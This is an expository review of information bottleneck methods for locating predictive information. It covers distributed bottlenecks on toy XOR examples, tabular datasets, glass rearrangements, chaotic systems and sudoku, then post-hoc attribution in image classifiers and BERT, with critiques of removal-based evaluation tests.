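By symmetry, the left side cannot exceed I(U4;X4) either. To provide r bits about the XOR, the codes must therefore carry at least r bits from each feature, or 2r in total. The pair's part of the loss is then at least 2βr − r, which is negative only if β is below 1/2. When β falls below 1/2, both features switch on together, each with a full bit. Partial codes are inefficient. If each code shows its coin half the time, the codes carry 1 bit in total but provide only a quarter of a bit about the XOR, because both coins are visible only a quarter of the time.

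The complete solution, assuming X1 wins over X2, is as follows.

| β | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Bits taken | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Unlike the ordinary bottleneck, the distributed version separates the two halves of the target, because one half requires 1 bit of input and the other requires 2. It also identifies a smallest sufficient set of features, {X1, X3, X4}, which neither of the two simple scores could do.

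Murphy and Bassett sampled 2,500 random pairs of encoders for a single XOR gate and trained the distributed bottleneck on the same gate. The best trade-offs formed a curve that rose slowly at first and then more steeply, as the derivation implies, and the trained codes followed it closely.

A real run can depart from the exact thresholds. The KL penalty for a nearly complete bit is more than 1 bit, so transmitting the XOR pair starts to lower the total loss only at some β below 1/2. A run that starts with both bottlenecks open may also keep them open past the threshold. Closing just one reduces the penalty by β but loses the whole bit about the target, so it raises the exact loss until β reaches 1.

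### Reading zeros and rankings

When a feature's code carries zero bits, the model's predictions cannot depend on that feature, but the feature may still be informative about the target. X2 gets zero bits because X1 already supplies the same bit. X3 and X4 get zero bits above β = 1/2 because the penalty for encoding them outweighs the benefit of the bit they jointly supply. A feature that is pure noise also gets zero bits, so these three cases cannot be distinguished from the allocation at a single β alone.

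Further runs can help separate them. Lowering β reveals X3 and X4 but not X2. Removing X1 and training again reveals X2, which then supplies the whole bit. Repeating the run from different initial weights may also reveal X2, if training happens to use it instead of X1.

Murphy and Bassett encountered redundancy when they trained a model to predict the colors of the *Mona Lisa* from positions in the painting. They described each position by its projections onto six axes, although any two are enough to locate a point. As β rose, the model came to rely on only two axes. They concluded that redundancy is not a serious challenge for the method. That is reasonable if the aim is a compact description of position, but the four discarded axes also carry information about color, and an analyst would be wrong to conclude that they are irrelevant because the model discarded them.

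The order in which features switch on also needs careful interpretation, because it reflects how much they provide per bit, not how much they provide in total. Suppose the target also included a third independent coin, and a fifth feature matched that coin nine times in ten. The new feature would switch on at β = (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. It would rank above X3 and X4, although it provides only 0.53 bits about the target and they jointly provide 1 bit.

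The disadvantage grows with the number of features that have to combine. If the target is whether an odd number of n fair coins landed heads, the argument for the XOR pair applies to each coin, so all n switch on only when β falls below 1/n. With ten coins, features that together determine the target stay at zero until β is below 0.1. A sweep that stops before then would miss them, and a ranking would place them below many weak features that are informative on their own.

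### Results on tabular data

Murphy and Bassett examined the allocations most closely on three datasets, each with a real-world outcome as its target. In Bikeshare, the 12 features describe the date, time and weather, and the target is the number of bicycles rented. In MiceProtein, the features are the levels of 77 proteins, and the target is which of eight groups a mouse belongs to. The groups differ in experimental treatment and in whether the mice have an extra chromosome that makes them a model of Down syndrome. In MIMIC-II, the features are 17 measurements of patients in intensive care, and the target is whether the patient dies.

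For Bikeshare, a few bits were enough for most of the accuracy, and most of them came from the hour of the day. The distinguishability matrices show how the detail builds up:

- With 2 bits in total, the model distinguished commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. It also separated hot from cold to some extent, but used nothing about the season or whether it was a working day.
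- With 4 bits, it used the working-day feature and separated the morning commute from the evening one.
- With 8 and 16 bits, it used nearly all the information in the hour, resolved temperature more finely and separated winter from the warmer seasons.

In a version of the model with two-component codes, the days of the week formed a soft grouping. The main distinction was between weekdays and weekends, and some days partly overlapped.

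The number of bits in these allocations partly reflects how many values a feature has. Identifying one of 24 hours takes up to 4.6 bits, whereas a yes-or-no feature such as the working day supplies at most 1. The hour can therefore have the larger allocation in a nearly unrestricted model even if some of its bits barely improve the prediction. The allocations at 2 and 4 bits are more informative about importance, because the penalty on information is high there and a bit is kept only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh that penalty.

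The other two datasets had no such short summary, as both needed information from many features at once. Some features reached their limit early, while others contributed more as the total information grew. In MIMIC-II, the first four features to contribute were oxygenation (how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood), age, kidney function and bilirubin (a marker of liver function).

Murphy and Bassett compared these results with LassoNet, a neural network with a penalty that removes whole features one after another. LassoNet also produces a series of models, but each model either includes a feature entirely or excludes it. On Bikeshare, its predictions improved only after it had included several whole features, while the distributed bottleneck could begin with a coarse version of the hour and a little information about the temperature.

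A second comparison was with neural additive models (NAMs), which learn a separate curve for each feature and add the curves together. Each curve shows how much the prediction rises or falls with the feature, which a distinguishability matrix does not show. However, NAMs cannot represent interactions between features, so in the four-feature example an additive model can learn the effect of X1 but learns nothing from X3 and X4. On Bikeshare, the NAM curves confirmed the main divisions of the day, but the curves for temperature and apparent temperature contradicted each other. Murphy and Bassett suspect this was due to interactions that the model could not represent. Redundancy is another possible cause, because when two features are nearly identical, an additive model can raise one curve and lower the other with little effect on their sum.

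They also compared accuracy on five datasets, including wine quality, a second, wider set of hospital records (MIMIC-III) and a Microsoft dataset for ranking search results. The columns for the two hospital datasets show how often the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, as a percentage of all such pairs. Higher is better in those two columns, and lower is better in the columns that measure error. NODE is an ensemble of decision trees trained like a neural network. NODE-GAM is an additive version of it, and NODE-GA²M also allows pairs of features to interact.

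| Method | Bikeshare (error) | Wine (error) | MIMIC-II (%) | MIMIC-III (%) | Microsoft (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 0.5908 |
| NODE-GAM | 100.7 | 0.71 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.5821 |
| NODE-GA²M | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 0.5618 |
| LassoNet | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 0.5667 |
| NODE | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 0.5570 |
| Distributed bottleneck | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 0.5790 |

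The benefit of letting features interact is clearest on Bikeshare, where the distributed bottleneck's error is 38.0 and the additive models' errors are about 100. With 4 bits of information, the bottleneck does about as well as the additive models do with complete information. It also has the best score on Wine and MIMIC-II, but its 0.3-point lead on MIMIC-II is well within the variation between runs, which is over a point for the leading methods.

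The other results are weaker. The distributed bottleneck came fourth of the six methods on the Microsoft data and fifth on MIMIC-III, behind even the two additive models that allow no interactions. Murphy and Bassett call its performance on several datasets middling. They point out that the method can in principle match an unrestricted network when β is near zero, but the MIMIC-III result shows that an analyst can't assume a particular run will do so. An allocation from a model that predicts poorly may leave out features that a better model would use.

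Murphy and Bassett warn that the compressions are easy to over-interpret, because soft groupings are unintuitive and because the method tracks what enters the second network, not what the network does with it. For example, the Bikeshare matrices show that the model separates the morning commute from the evening one, but not which of them raises the predicted number of rentals, or by how much. The method therefore does not support claims about how changing an input would change the output. Murphy and Bassett recommend it as a supplement to other methods, and suggest using it to find a smaller set of features for a model that shows their effects more clearly.

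The allocations also describe models trained under the penalty, which may work differently from a model already in use. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) compares this approach with inserting a bottleneck into a finished network. The second approach examines the existing model, but the inserted noise creates conditions that were absent from its training, so the model may behave differently than it normally does.

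## Locating predictive information in complex systems

The columns in a table of bicycle rentals have obvious meanings, but a physical system may have thousands of small parts, and most of what they do has no bearing on the behavior of the whole. In their 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Murphy and Bassett claim that one can find the small-scale variation that predicts large-scale behavior without understanding the function that links the two. A neural network learns that function and can remain a black box, because the separate bottlenecks measure only the information that goes into it. The claim concerns only prediction, and a bit that predicts an event need not be part of its cause.

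### A circuit with ten inputs

The first test used a randomly generated network of AND, OR and XOR gates that maps ten binary inputs to one output, Y. Because the network's rules are known and all 1,024 input combinations are equally likely, one can calculate exactly how much information any set of inputs carries about Y.

The sweep over β used X3 alone when information was most limited, then X3 and X10 when more was allowed, and eventually all ten inputs. X3 passes through the fewest gates on its way to the output. X10 is more surprising, because it enters an XOR gate, where an input is often useless by itself. Murphy and Bassett explain in the first version of the study, from 2022, that the gate's other input is 1 more often than 0. If it were 1 three-quarters of the time, X10 alone would predict the gate's output with 75% accuracy and carry 0.19 bits about it. Inputs with identical roles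 in the circuit, such as X1 and X2, received nearly identical codes.

To check the result, Murphy and Bassett calculated the information in all 1,024 subsets of the inputs. The single sweep closely followed the upper edge of these values and found most of the subsets that are the best of their size. Some misses are expected, because even the exact solution can skip a size. In the four-feature example, it goes from {X1} to {X1, X3, X4} because no pair provides more information than X1 alone.

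The circuit is an easy test because its inputs are independent coin flips, so it can't show how the method handles duplicate inputs.

Six smaller circuits allowed a comparison with logistic regression and Shapley values. Logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each input, captured less than 0.2 bits about the output in four of them because it cannot represent XOR. Shapley values, which average the information an input adds over every possible order of adding the inputs, ranked the inputs exactly as the bottleneck did in all six. The bottleneck therefore adds nothing to the ranking in circuits this small, but it does show how the inputs combine. In a circuit with three inputs and only XOR gates, all three Shapley values are equal, as they would be if each input contributed independently. The bottleneck's curve distinguishes these cases because, for the XOR circuit,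 it stays near zero until the codes carry substantial information about all three inputs.

### Where a glass will rearrange

The second test concerned an open problem in physics. A solid under strain deforms elastically until a small group of its particles suddenly shifts. In a crystal, these shifts start at defects, which are easy to see because they interrupt a regular pattern. A glass has no regular pattern, so its weak spots are hard to identify. *Predicting plasticity in disordered solids from structural indicators* (Richard, Ozawa and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 candidate indicators in simulated two-dimensional glasses.

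Murphy and Bassett used two of these glasses, one cooled gradually and the other rapidly, each a mixture of small and large particles. They had data on 7,255 rearrangements in the first glass and 10,178 in the second. For each rearrangement, they paired the surroundings of the small particle where it began with those of another small particle, chosen at random from the same moment. The target is whether a rearrangement is about to begin at the central particle. Because of the pairing, guessing is right half the time. The features are 100 densities, which measure roughly how many particles of each size lie at each of 50 distances from the center.

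| Cooling | Accuracy with 1 bit | Accuracy with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| Rapid | 69.5% | 85.4% |

For comparison, Murphy and Bassett trained a support vector machine, which separates the two classes using a weighted sum of all 100 densities at full precision. The bottleneck reached comparable accuracy at about 20 bits. They tuned both methods on the held-out data they used to report accuracy, so all the reported accuracies may be slightly too high.

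Twenty bits of information from the densities is a lot for predicting a yes-or-no target, which has only 1 bit in total. An accuracy of 91.3% implies at least 0.57 bits of information about that target. The prediction uses so many bits because the evidence is spread thinly over many densities, most of which supplied a bit or less.

The difference between the two glasses matches an earlier finding by Richard and colleagues that indicators are generally less accurate in glasses that deform easily, where many regions are soft from the start.

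The average density around a particle has peaks at distances where neighbors gather and troughs at distances where few particles sit. In both glasses, the most predictive bits came from the troughs nearest the center. For the gradually cooled glass, the first bit combined fractions of a bit from several densities, mainly those at the first troughs for small and large particles. Both codes acted as thresholds. The model could not distinguish densities on the same side of the cutoff, and could only partly distinguish those on opposite sides. The cutoff fell where it best separated sites that were about to rearrange from those that were not.

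At 20 bits, some codes for the rapidly cooled glass were more detailed. The code for the first peak of small particles had several thresholds, so it effectively counted the particles there. This is partly because of how the features were built. As Schoenholz (2017) points out in *Combining Machine Learning and Physics to Understand Glassy Systems*, each of these densities essentially counts the particles near a given distance.

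Physicists already knew that such densities predict rearrangements. In *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids*, Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2015) trained a support vector machine on 166 measurements of a simulated three-dimensional liquid. They called a particle's distance from the dividing boundary its softness. The most important measurements were the densities at the first peaks, and two of these alone gave 77% accuracy. Particles with more neighbors at the first peaks were more stable, which fits an older picture of particles caged by their neighbors.

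The emphasis on troughs instead of peaks is therefore the most novel physical finding of the glass study. It is unlikely to be an artifact of the method, since the support vector machine's weights and the estimated Shapley values broadly matched the bottleneck's results on which distances matter in these glasses. But it doesn't refute the earlier result, which came from a warm, three-dimensional liquid rather than a cold, sheared, two-dimensional solid. The two findings may also reflect the same rearrangement, since a neighbor that moves from a peak to a trough changes the density at both.

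The order in which individual densities appear is less certain. In the 2022 version, Murphy and Bassett reported that the density of large particles in the first trough alone gave nearly 85% accuracy for the gradually cooled glass. In the 2024 version, the first bit was spread over several densities and gave 71.8% accuracy. Both results can be right, because one density can supply more than one bit, but they give different impressions of how simple the glass is.

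The method's practical advantage is speed. According to Murphy and Bassett, researchers studying softness trained millions of support vector machines on different subsets of densities to find the most informative ones. A bottleneck experiment on the glass took several hours.

### Changing the measurements

The densities were a fortunate choice because physicists had already found that a simple weighted sum of them predicts rearrangements well. To see what would happen without them, Murphy and Bassett described the surroundings by the positions and sizes of the 50 particles nearest the center. They used the same encoder to compress every particle. They then fed the codes into a version of the transformer, a neural network that can relate many items to one another, that ignores the order of the items.

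The main finding about location also held in the rapidly cooled glass, where, with 66 bits in total, the particles in the first troughs supplied the most information. The codes contained a particle's distance from the center but almost nothing about its direction, although the encoder received both. This is good evidence that distance matters, but it is slightly weakened because Murphy and Bassett also supplied the distance and its logarithm as inputs, which made distance easier to encode.

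Other findings have no counterpart in the new measurements. A threshold on the density at some distance is a property of a whole group of particles, so no code for a single particle can contain it. If the model counts particles, it must now do so after the bottleneck, a stage the method does not measure. The 66 bits also cannot be compared with the earlier 20, because the two figures measure different things.

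Direction could be relevant despite the lack of directional information. The angle between two neighbors, as seen from the center, depends on the positions of both, so using it incurs a penalty for both, as with X3 and X4. That penalty may outweigh what direction adds to the prediction.

The choice of measurements can make the same relationship look complicated or simple. Suppose a point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a square, and the target is which side of a diagonal it is on. The horizontal and vertical coordinates each carry 0.28 bits about the target on their own. If separate encoders compress the two coordinates, no finite number of bits is enough to identify the side every time, because points closer to the diagonal require greater precision. If the input is instead a single feature, the signed distance from the diagonal, one bit is enough because the sign gives the side.

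Murphy and Bassett saw this effect in black-and-white images described by horizontal and vertical coordinates. An image divided by a slanted line required information from both coordinates, and as β rose the model reduced it to a horizontal gradient. A checkerboard required just 1 bit from each coordinate. The simplified versions of the *Mona Lisa* also depended on the description, with horizontal and vertical coordinates producing rectangular blocks and projections onto six axes producing diamond shapes.

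In the four-feature example, replacing X3 with X3 XOR X4 has a similar effect. The second half of Y then requires 1 bit of input instead of 2, so the new feature supplies it whenever β is below 1, and X4 supplies nothing at any β. Both allocations are valid, but "X4 matters" is incomplete without a list of the other features.

### Chaotic motion

In a chaotic system, small differences between two states grow exponentially, so any measurement of limited precision eventually becomes useless for prediction. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck*, studied this loss in a system where one pendulum hangs from the end of another. The system's state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. For each pair of arm lengths, they simulated 10,000 trajectories with the same energy and trained networks to predict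 the state after a set delay from a compressed version of the current state.

The first analysis used a single bottleneck for the whole state. As the delay grew, the same number of bits about the present provided less information about the future, as chaos theory predicts. The codes grouped states that would end up in similar positions after the delay, even if they differed at the start. With a separate bottleneck for each of the four variables, the variables of the longer arm became more informative about the future.

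The result for the longer arm is plausible, but the allocations should be interpreted with caution. Because every trajectory has the same energy, knowing three of the variables leaves only a few possible values for the fourth. The variables are therefore partly redundant, and the method tends to favor one of several redundant features.

The study's results support comparisons between delays, energies and arm lengths, but they do not measure how fast the pendulum loses information. Murphy and Bassett warn that their bounds on information need careful checking before being used for absolute measurements. The link between information loss and Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby trajectories separate, was established theory before the study, although the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) credits the study with revealing it.

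A second study examined how best to measure a chaotic system repeatedly. One such system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole part. Recording only whether the number is below or above 1/2 gives its first binary digit, and each doubling moves the next digit into first place. A long enough series of these crude measurements therefore identifies the starting number to any desired precision. Each measurement provides 1 bit, which equals the system's *metric entropy*, the rate at which it creates information. Using a threshold of 1/4 instead would provide at most 0.81 bits per step and lose some of that information.

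For most systems, it is hard to find the right way to divide the possible states into regions. *Machine-learning optimized measurements of chaotic dynamical systems via the information bottleneck* (Murphy and Bassett, 2023) treats this search as a distributed bottleneck problem. The features are successive states of the system, all compressed by the same encoder, and the target is one exact state from the same sequence. In a deterministic system, one exact state determines all later ones, so codes that identify it capture the whole trajectory. After training, the encoder deterministically assigned each state one of two labels, which divided the possible states into two regions.

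They tested this on three standard chaotic systems, the logistic, Hénon and Ikeda maps, without giving the networks the equations. With sequences of about 10 states, the learned divisions consistently captured at least 99% of the metric entropy. For the logistic and Hénon maps, they were slight variations of divisions that physicists already knew. The study mainly recovered known answers, as intended, because such a search can only be checked against known answers.

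The learned division of the logistic map did not perfectly match the known one. An ideal measurement captures all the information with as few bits as possible. The known division captures it all with 0.82 bits per measurement, whereas the learned one used 0.99. The training procedure may explain the difference, because it stopped only when the information per measurement exceeded 1 bit.

The learned division also depended on which state in the sequence was the target. Different targets produced different-looking regions, but most were the same division moved forward or backward in time. They captured nearly the same amount of information, so the shape of one learned region is by itself weak evidence about which states are special.

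All these studies start from the system's known state variables. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) addresses the case where a researcher has only complex recordings. Its method learns the variables by compressing two sets of observations into separate codes and keeping the information the codes share.

### Descriptions of a whole system

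The studies so far all have a target. Murphy and colleagues' paper on the space of descriptions (*Physical Review Letters*, 2025) has none and instead examines how the parts of a system relate to one another. A *description* is a set of codes, one for each part, and each code keeps some of the information about its part. The method searches among descriptions with a given total number of bits for those that are extreme in some respect.

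One such respect is total correlation, the amount of information that the codes repeat. Another is *O-information*, written Ω, which for N parts is

Ω(U) = (N − 2) I(U;X) + Σ [I(U_i;X_i) − I(U_−i;X_−i)]

Here U_−i means all the codes except the one for part i. A positive value means redundancy dominates, and a negative value means synergy dominates. With complete codes, three copies of a coin flip give 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1 bit, while two coin flips and their XOR give 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 bit.

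O-information measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. The four features and the two halves of Y, treated as six parts, form three copies of one coin and a separate XOR group. The copies have an O-information of 1 and the XOR group has −1, so the total is 0, the same as for six unrelated coins. Searching over descriptions can avoid this cancellation, because one description can cover only the copies and another only the XOR group.

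Murphy and colleagues tried the search on three systems. The first has five spins, tiny magnets that each point up or down. Some pairs tend to align, and others tend to point in opposite directions. The most redundant 3-bit description covered a chain of spins that tend to align. The most synergistic covered a triangle of spins whose pairwise tendencies cannot all be satisfied at once. A physicist could have guessed both from the system's diagram. Allowing partial information about each spin made the search easier but revealed nothing new.

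Partial information mattered more for the second system, a 4×4 sudoku board, in which each of the digits 1 to 4 appears once in every row, column and quadrant. Only 288 boards are valid, so identifying one takes 8.2 bits, although the 16 squares carry 2 bits each. A description with more than 8.2 bits in total must therefore be partly redundant, and in the search, all descriptions beyond about 16 bits were highly redundant. The most redundant ones were easy to understand because they kept the same information about every square, such as whether it contains one particular digit.

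The most synergistic description found was an intricate pattern of partial information, symmetrical about the board's diagonal. It was more synergistic than any selection of whole squares, so an analysis that only includes or excludes each square would have missed it. This is a discovery about sudoku, but its meaning is unclear, and Murphy and colleagues call the synergistic descriptions less comprehensible. It may also not be the most synergistic description possible. Its synergy was several standard deviations from the average of a million random descriptions, but there are more than 10¹⁸ ways to group the digits in all the squares.

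For their third system, English spelling, Murphy and colleagues took four-letter sequences from common words on Wikipedia, either whole four-letter words or halves of eight-letter words. The codes that maximized total correlation singled out four-letter words that start with "th" and second halves that end in "ed" or "ing". English readers already know these patterns, so they serve as a check on the method. Less obviously, descriptions of the first halves of eight-letter words were almost entirely synergistic, while those of four-letter words were more redundant. The synergy was greatest when the codes kept only 10 to 12 bits about the four letters, so the usual analysis, which includes each letter in full, would have understated the synergy.

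## Bottlenecks inside neural networks

In the studies so far, the bottleneck was part of the model throughout training. To explain an existing network, an analyst can instead add noise to its internal activity and measure how much of that activity a single prediction requires. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach for image classifiers in *Restricting the Flow*, calling it *information bottleneck attribution*. The method is *post-hoc*, meaning it leaves the finished network's weights unchanged.

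### Replacing activations with noise

Each layer of an image network produces a grid of *activations*, often with hundreds of numbers at each location. The method picks one layer and mixes each activation R with random noise ε:

U = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The share λ ranges from 0, where only noise gets through, to 1, where the activation passes unchanged. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the activation over many images, so the next layer receives values in their usual range.

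The loss is the one Alemi and colleagues used, the classifier's loss for the correct class plus β times a KL penalty, but only λ changes during the fitting. For an activation that lies z standard deviations from its mean, the penalty in bits is

[λ²z² + (1 − λ)² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − λ)] / (2 ln 2)

An activation two standard deviations above its mean contributes 1.2 bits at λ = 1/2 and 5 bits at λ = 0.9. Summing the bits at each location and enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives a heat map.

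Schulz and colleagues offer two ways to find λ. The per-image version starts with almost no noise (λ = 0.993) and adjusts λ in ten steps, each with ten noisy copies of the image. The other version trains a second network on the whole training set to predict λ from the first network's activations at several depths, so it needs no fitting for a new image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, identifies the separate optimization for every explanation as the drawback of the approach.

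Schulz and colleagues compared their method with ten baselines, including random scores, on two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the main test, a *degradation test*, they cut each image into tiles and replaced them one by one with a constant color, once starting from the highest-scoring tile and once from the lowest. A good map makes the class probability fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the test score is the area between the two curves. A second test measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, was the closest competitor in five of the table's six columns.

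| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | ResNet-50, box | VGG-16, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Bottleneck, per image (β = 10/k) | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Bottleneck, learned predictor | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

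Here k is the number of activations in the layer. The per-image version beat every baseline in five of the six columns, but its leads on the degradation test are small. Schulz and colleagues also tuned their own settings for the best degradation score, while they ran the baselines with the settings their inventors had suggested. The lead on the box test is much larger, but a map scores well on that test by finding the object, whether or not the network relies on it. If a network recognized a locomotive by the train tracks, a possibility Schulz and colleagues mention, a map that correctly highlighted the tracks would score badly.

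A further check replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The bottleneck maps changed substantially, as they should if they describe the network. The maps of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that modifies the gradients, stayed similar even when many of the weights were random.

### Unnecessary and unused information

The method's main theoretical appeal is a guarantee that regions scored at zero are not necessary for the prediction. The penalty is zero only if λ is zero, in which case the activation is entirely noise and carries no information about the image. The bound wrongly treats the activations as independent, but this can only overestimate the information. If the network still predicts the class, it can do so without whatever the noise replaced.

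This reasoning holds for locations in the chosen layer that score exactly zero. It is weaker for regions that score *near* zero, because many small scores could add up to more information than the prediction needs. The ResNet-50 layer has about 400,000 activations, and at β = 10/k the average penalty was about 0.1 for each. The total is tens of thousands of bits, while identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only 10. The guarantee also does not apply directly to pixels, because earlier layers have already spread information from each pixel to neighboring locations.

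A more basic limitation is that a network can use information it does not need. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use information from an area scored zero when no noise is added. Their results show that the noise can remove information that had affected the output. Without a bottleneck, ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the images correctly. With the per-image bottleneck, accuracy rose to 98.4% at β = 10/k and to 100% at β = 1/k. The fitting procedure is given the correct class, so it can remove the evidence that had led the network to a wrong one. With the learned predictor, which does not receive the class, accuracy stayed below the original 76.0%, at 66.0% and 73.5% for the same two settings.

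The four-feature example, where X2 copies X1, shows the difference on a small scale. Suppose a model computes the first half of its output as X1 OR X2, which is 1 if either coin is 1. The model is right on every real input. When both coins are 1, replacing X2 with a random coin leaves the output at 1, so X2 can receive a score of zero, and so can X1. But the model uses both, and replacing both with random coins makes the output wrong a quarter of the time. The zero for X2 shows only that the model could do without X2 as long as it had X1.

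Similarly, if a photograph contains several dogs, the per-image version may discard some of them, since one is enough to identify the class. Schulz and colleagues report that the map can vary slightly from run to run even with a single object.

### Choosing where to insert the bottleneck

The method requires a choice of layer, and much of the later work tries to address the consequences of that choice. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) extended the method from images to language by applying it to BERT, a transformer that represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). They inserted the bottleneck at layer 9 and summed the bits for each token. They then removed the top 11% of tokens from the text and measured how far the probability of the target class fell in the original model. They compared the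 method with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behavior around one input, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients on a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Task | Random | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| Inference, familiar genres (MNLI) | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
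| Inference, new genres (MNLI) | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

The bottleneck did best on every task except news topics, where removing the chosen tokens hardly mattered for any method. The result depended on the layer, and on film reviews layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores. At layer 1 each position still mostly represents its own token, but by layer 9 attention has mixed information from the whole text into every position. A high score at layer 9 therefore applies to the position, but the information there may have come from other words.

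In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) identified a trade-off in where to place the bottleneck in image networks. Late layers have coarse grids, so stretching them to the size of the image blurs the map. Early layers have finer grids, but the matched bell curve is a poor approximation there. It greatly overestimates the information, so the penalty removes even relevant activations. For one photograph of a broom, the broom gradually disappeared from the map as the bottleneck moved towards the input.

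Their method builds a bottleneck on the pixels in three steps. They first fit an ordinary bottleneck at a deep layer, where the approximation is better. Next they search for a noisy version of the image that produces the same distribution of activations at that layer. Finally they use this noisy image, instead of the simple bell curve, as the reference distribution for a bottleneck on the pixels themselves. The method gives scores at full resolution and works for networks whose layers have no spatial grid. Computing a map takes 24 seconds on one graphics card.

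On a test of how tightly the pixel scores fit the box around the object, Zhang and colleagues' new method achieved 0.476 and the original bottleneck 0.356. But Guided Backpropagation achieved 0.421, even though its maps barely depend on the network's weights, so the test measures a map's sharpness more than its faithfulness to the network. The better evidence for the new method is that it also had the best results when Zhang and colleagues inserted and deleted pixels in order of their scores.

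In vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, the bottleneck can highlight different features depending on the layer where it is inserted. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, show an image for which it highlights a barrel at one layer and different parts of the wheels at two others. No single layer consistently gave the best map, so they insert noise at a series of layers and use the same λ for a given patch at all of them. A patch can score zero only if the model can do without it at every one of these layers.

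To avoid choosing a separate β for each layer, Hong and colleagues penalize only the information that passes the first bottleneck. They argue that successive layers share less information as noise accumulates, so the amount passing the first bottleneck is an upper bound on the average across layers. The data processing inequality does not guarantee this, because the next layer can also pass on the noise added at the previous one. If the assumption fails, the number of bits is unreliable unless it is exactly zero, in which case the patch is pure noise at all the chosen layers.

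Hong and colleagues tested the method on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which the experimenters know which parts distinguish the species. The method scored highest overall, with 89.8 out of 100, compared with 80.8 for the single-layer bottleneck. Most of the gain came from contrastivity, which measures whether the map changes appropriately with the class it is meant to explain. That score rose from 71.7 to 98.2.

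All these versions fit λ to a class label. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) removes the need for a label in models that match images with text. Its method keeps the information in the image that predicts the caption's representation, and the information in the caption that predicts the image's representation.

### Testing attributions by removing inputs

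Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests that remove inputs and observe the output. Replacing a tile with a gray square may change the output because the network used the tile's content, or because it was never trained on images with gray squares. Deleting pixels from a complete image and inserting them into an empty one should also rank methods the same way, but *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes cases where a method does well on one test and badly on the other.

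A common remedy is *remove-and-retrain*. The experimenter deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, but as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out, it is no longer the network under study. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) leaves the test out of its benchmark because the test measures which pixels matter in the data, not which ones a given model uses. In the four-feature example, if a model uses X1 and ignores X2, the correct attribution gives X1 all the credit for the first half of Y. But if the experimenter removes X1, a new model learns to use X2 and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test.

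Another problem is that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. If an attribution map outlines a bird precisely, deleting the bird leaves its silhouette. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the pixel values from the information in the shape. Its test, ROAD, fills the gaps so that the shape is harder to recognize, and does not require retraining.

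Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used the data processing inequality to look for a remaining bias. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, since the blur has no access to the network, so it should not make the map a better explanation. They made 81 comparisons, blurring maps from nine methods and baselines on three datasets at three rates of deletion. Blurring improved the remove-and-retrain result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78.

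Deleting a compact block destroys more of an image than deleting scattered pixels. Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph at random, without using a network to choose the pixels. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one rectangle. Zhang and colleagues had found the same effect in 2021. Two methods with smooth maps slightly outperformed theirs on remove-and-retrain, but the difference disappeared when they smoothed their own map. Hong and colleagues report a clear lead on ROAD, but their FunnyBirds result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the shape of the deleted area.

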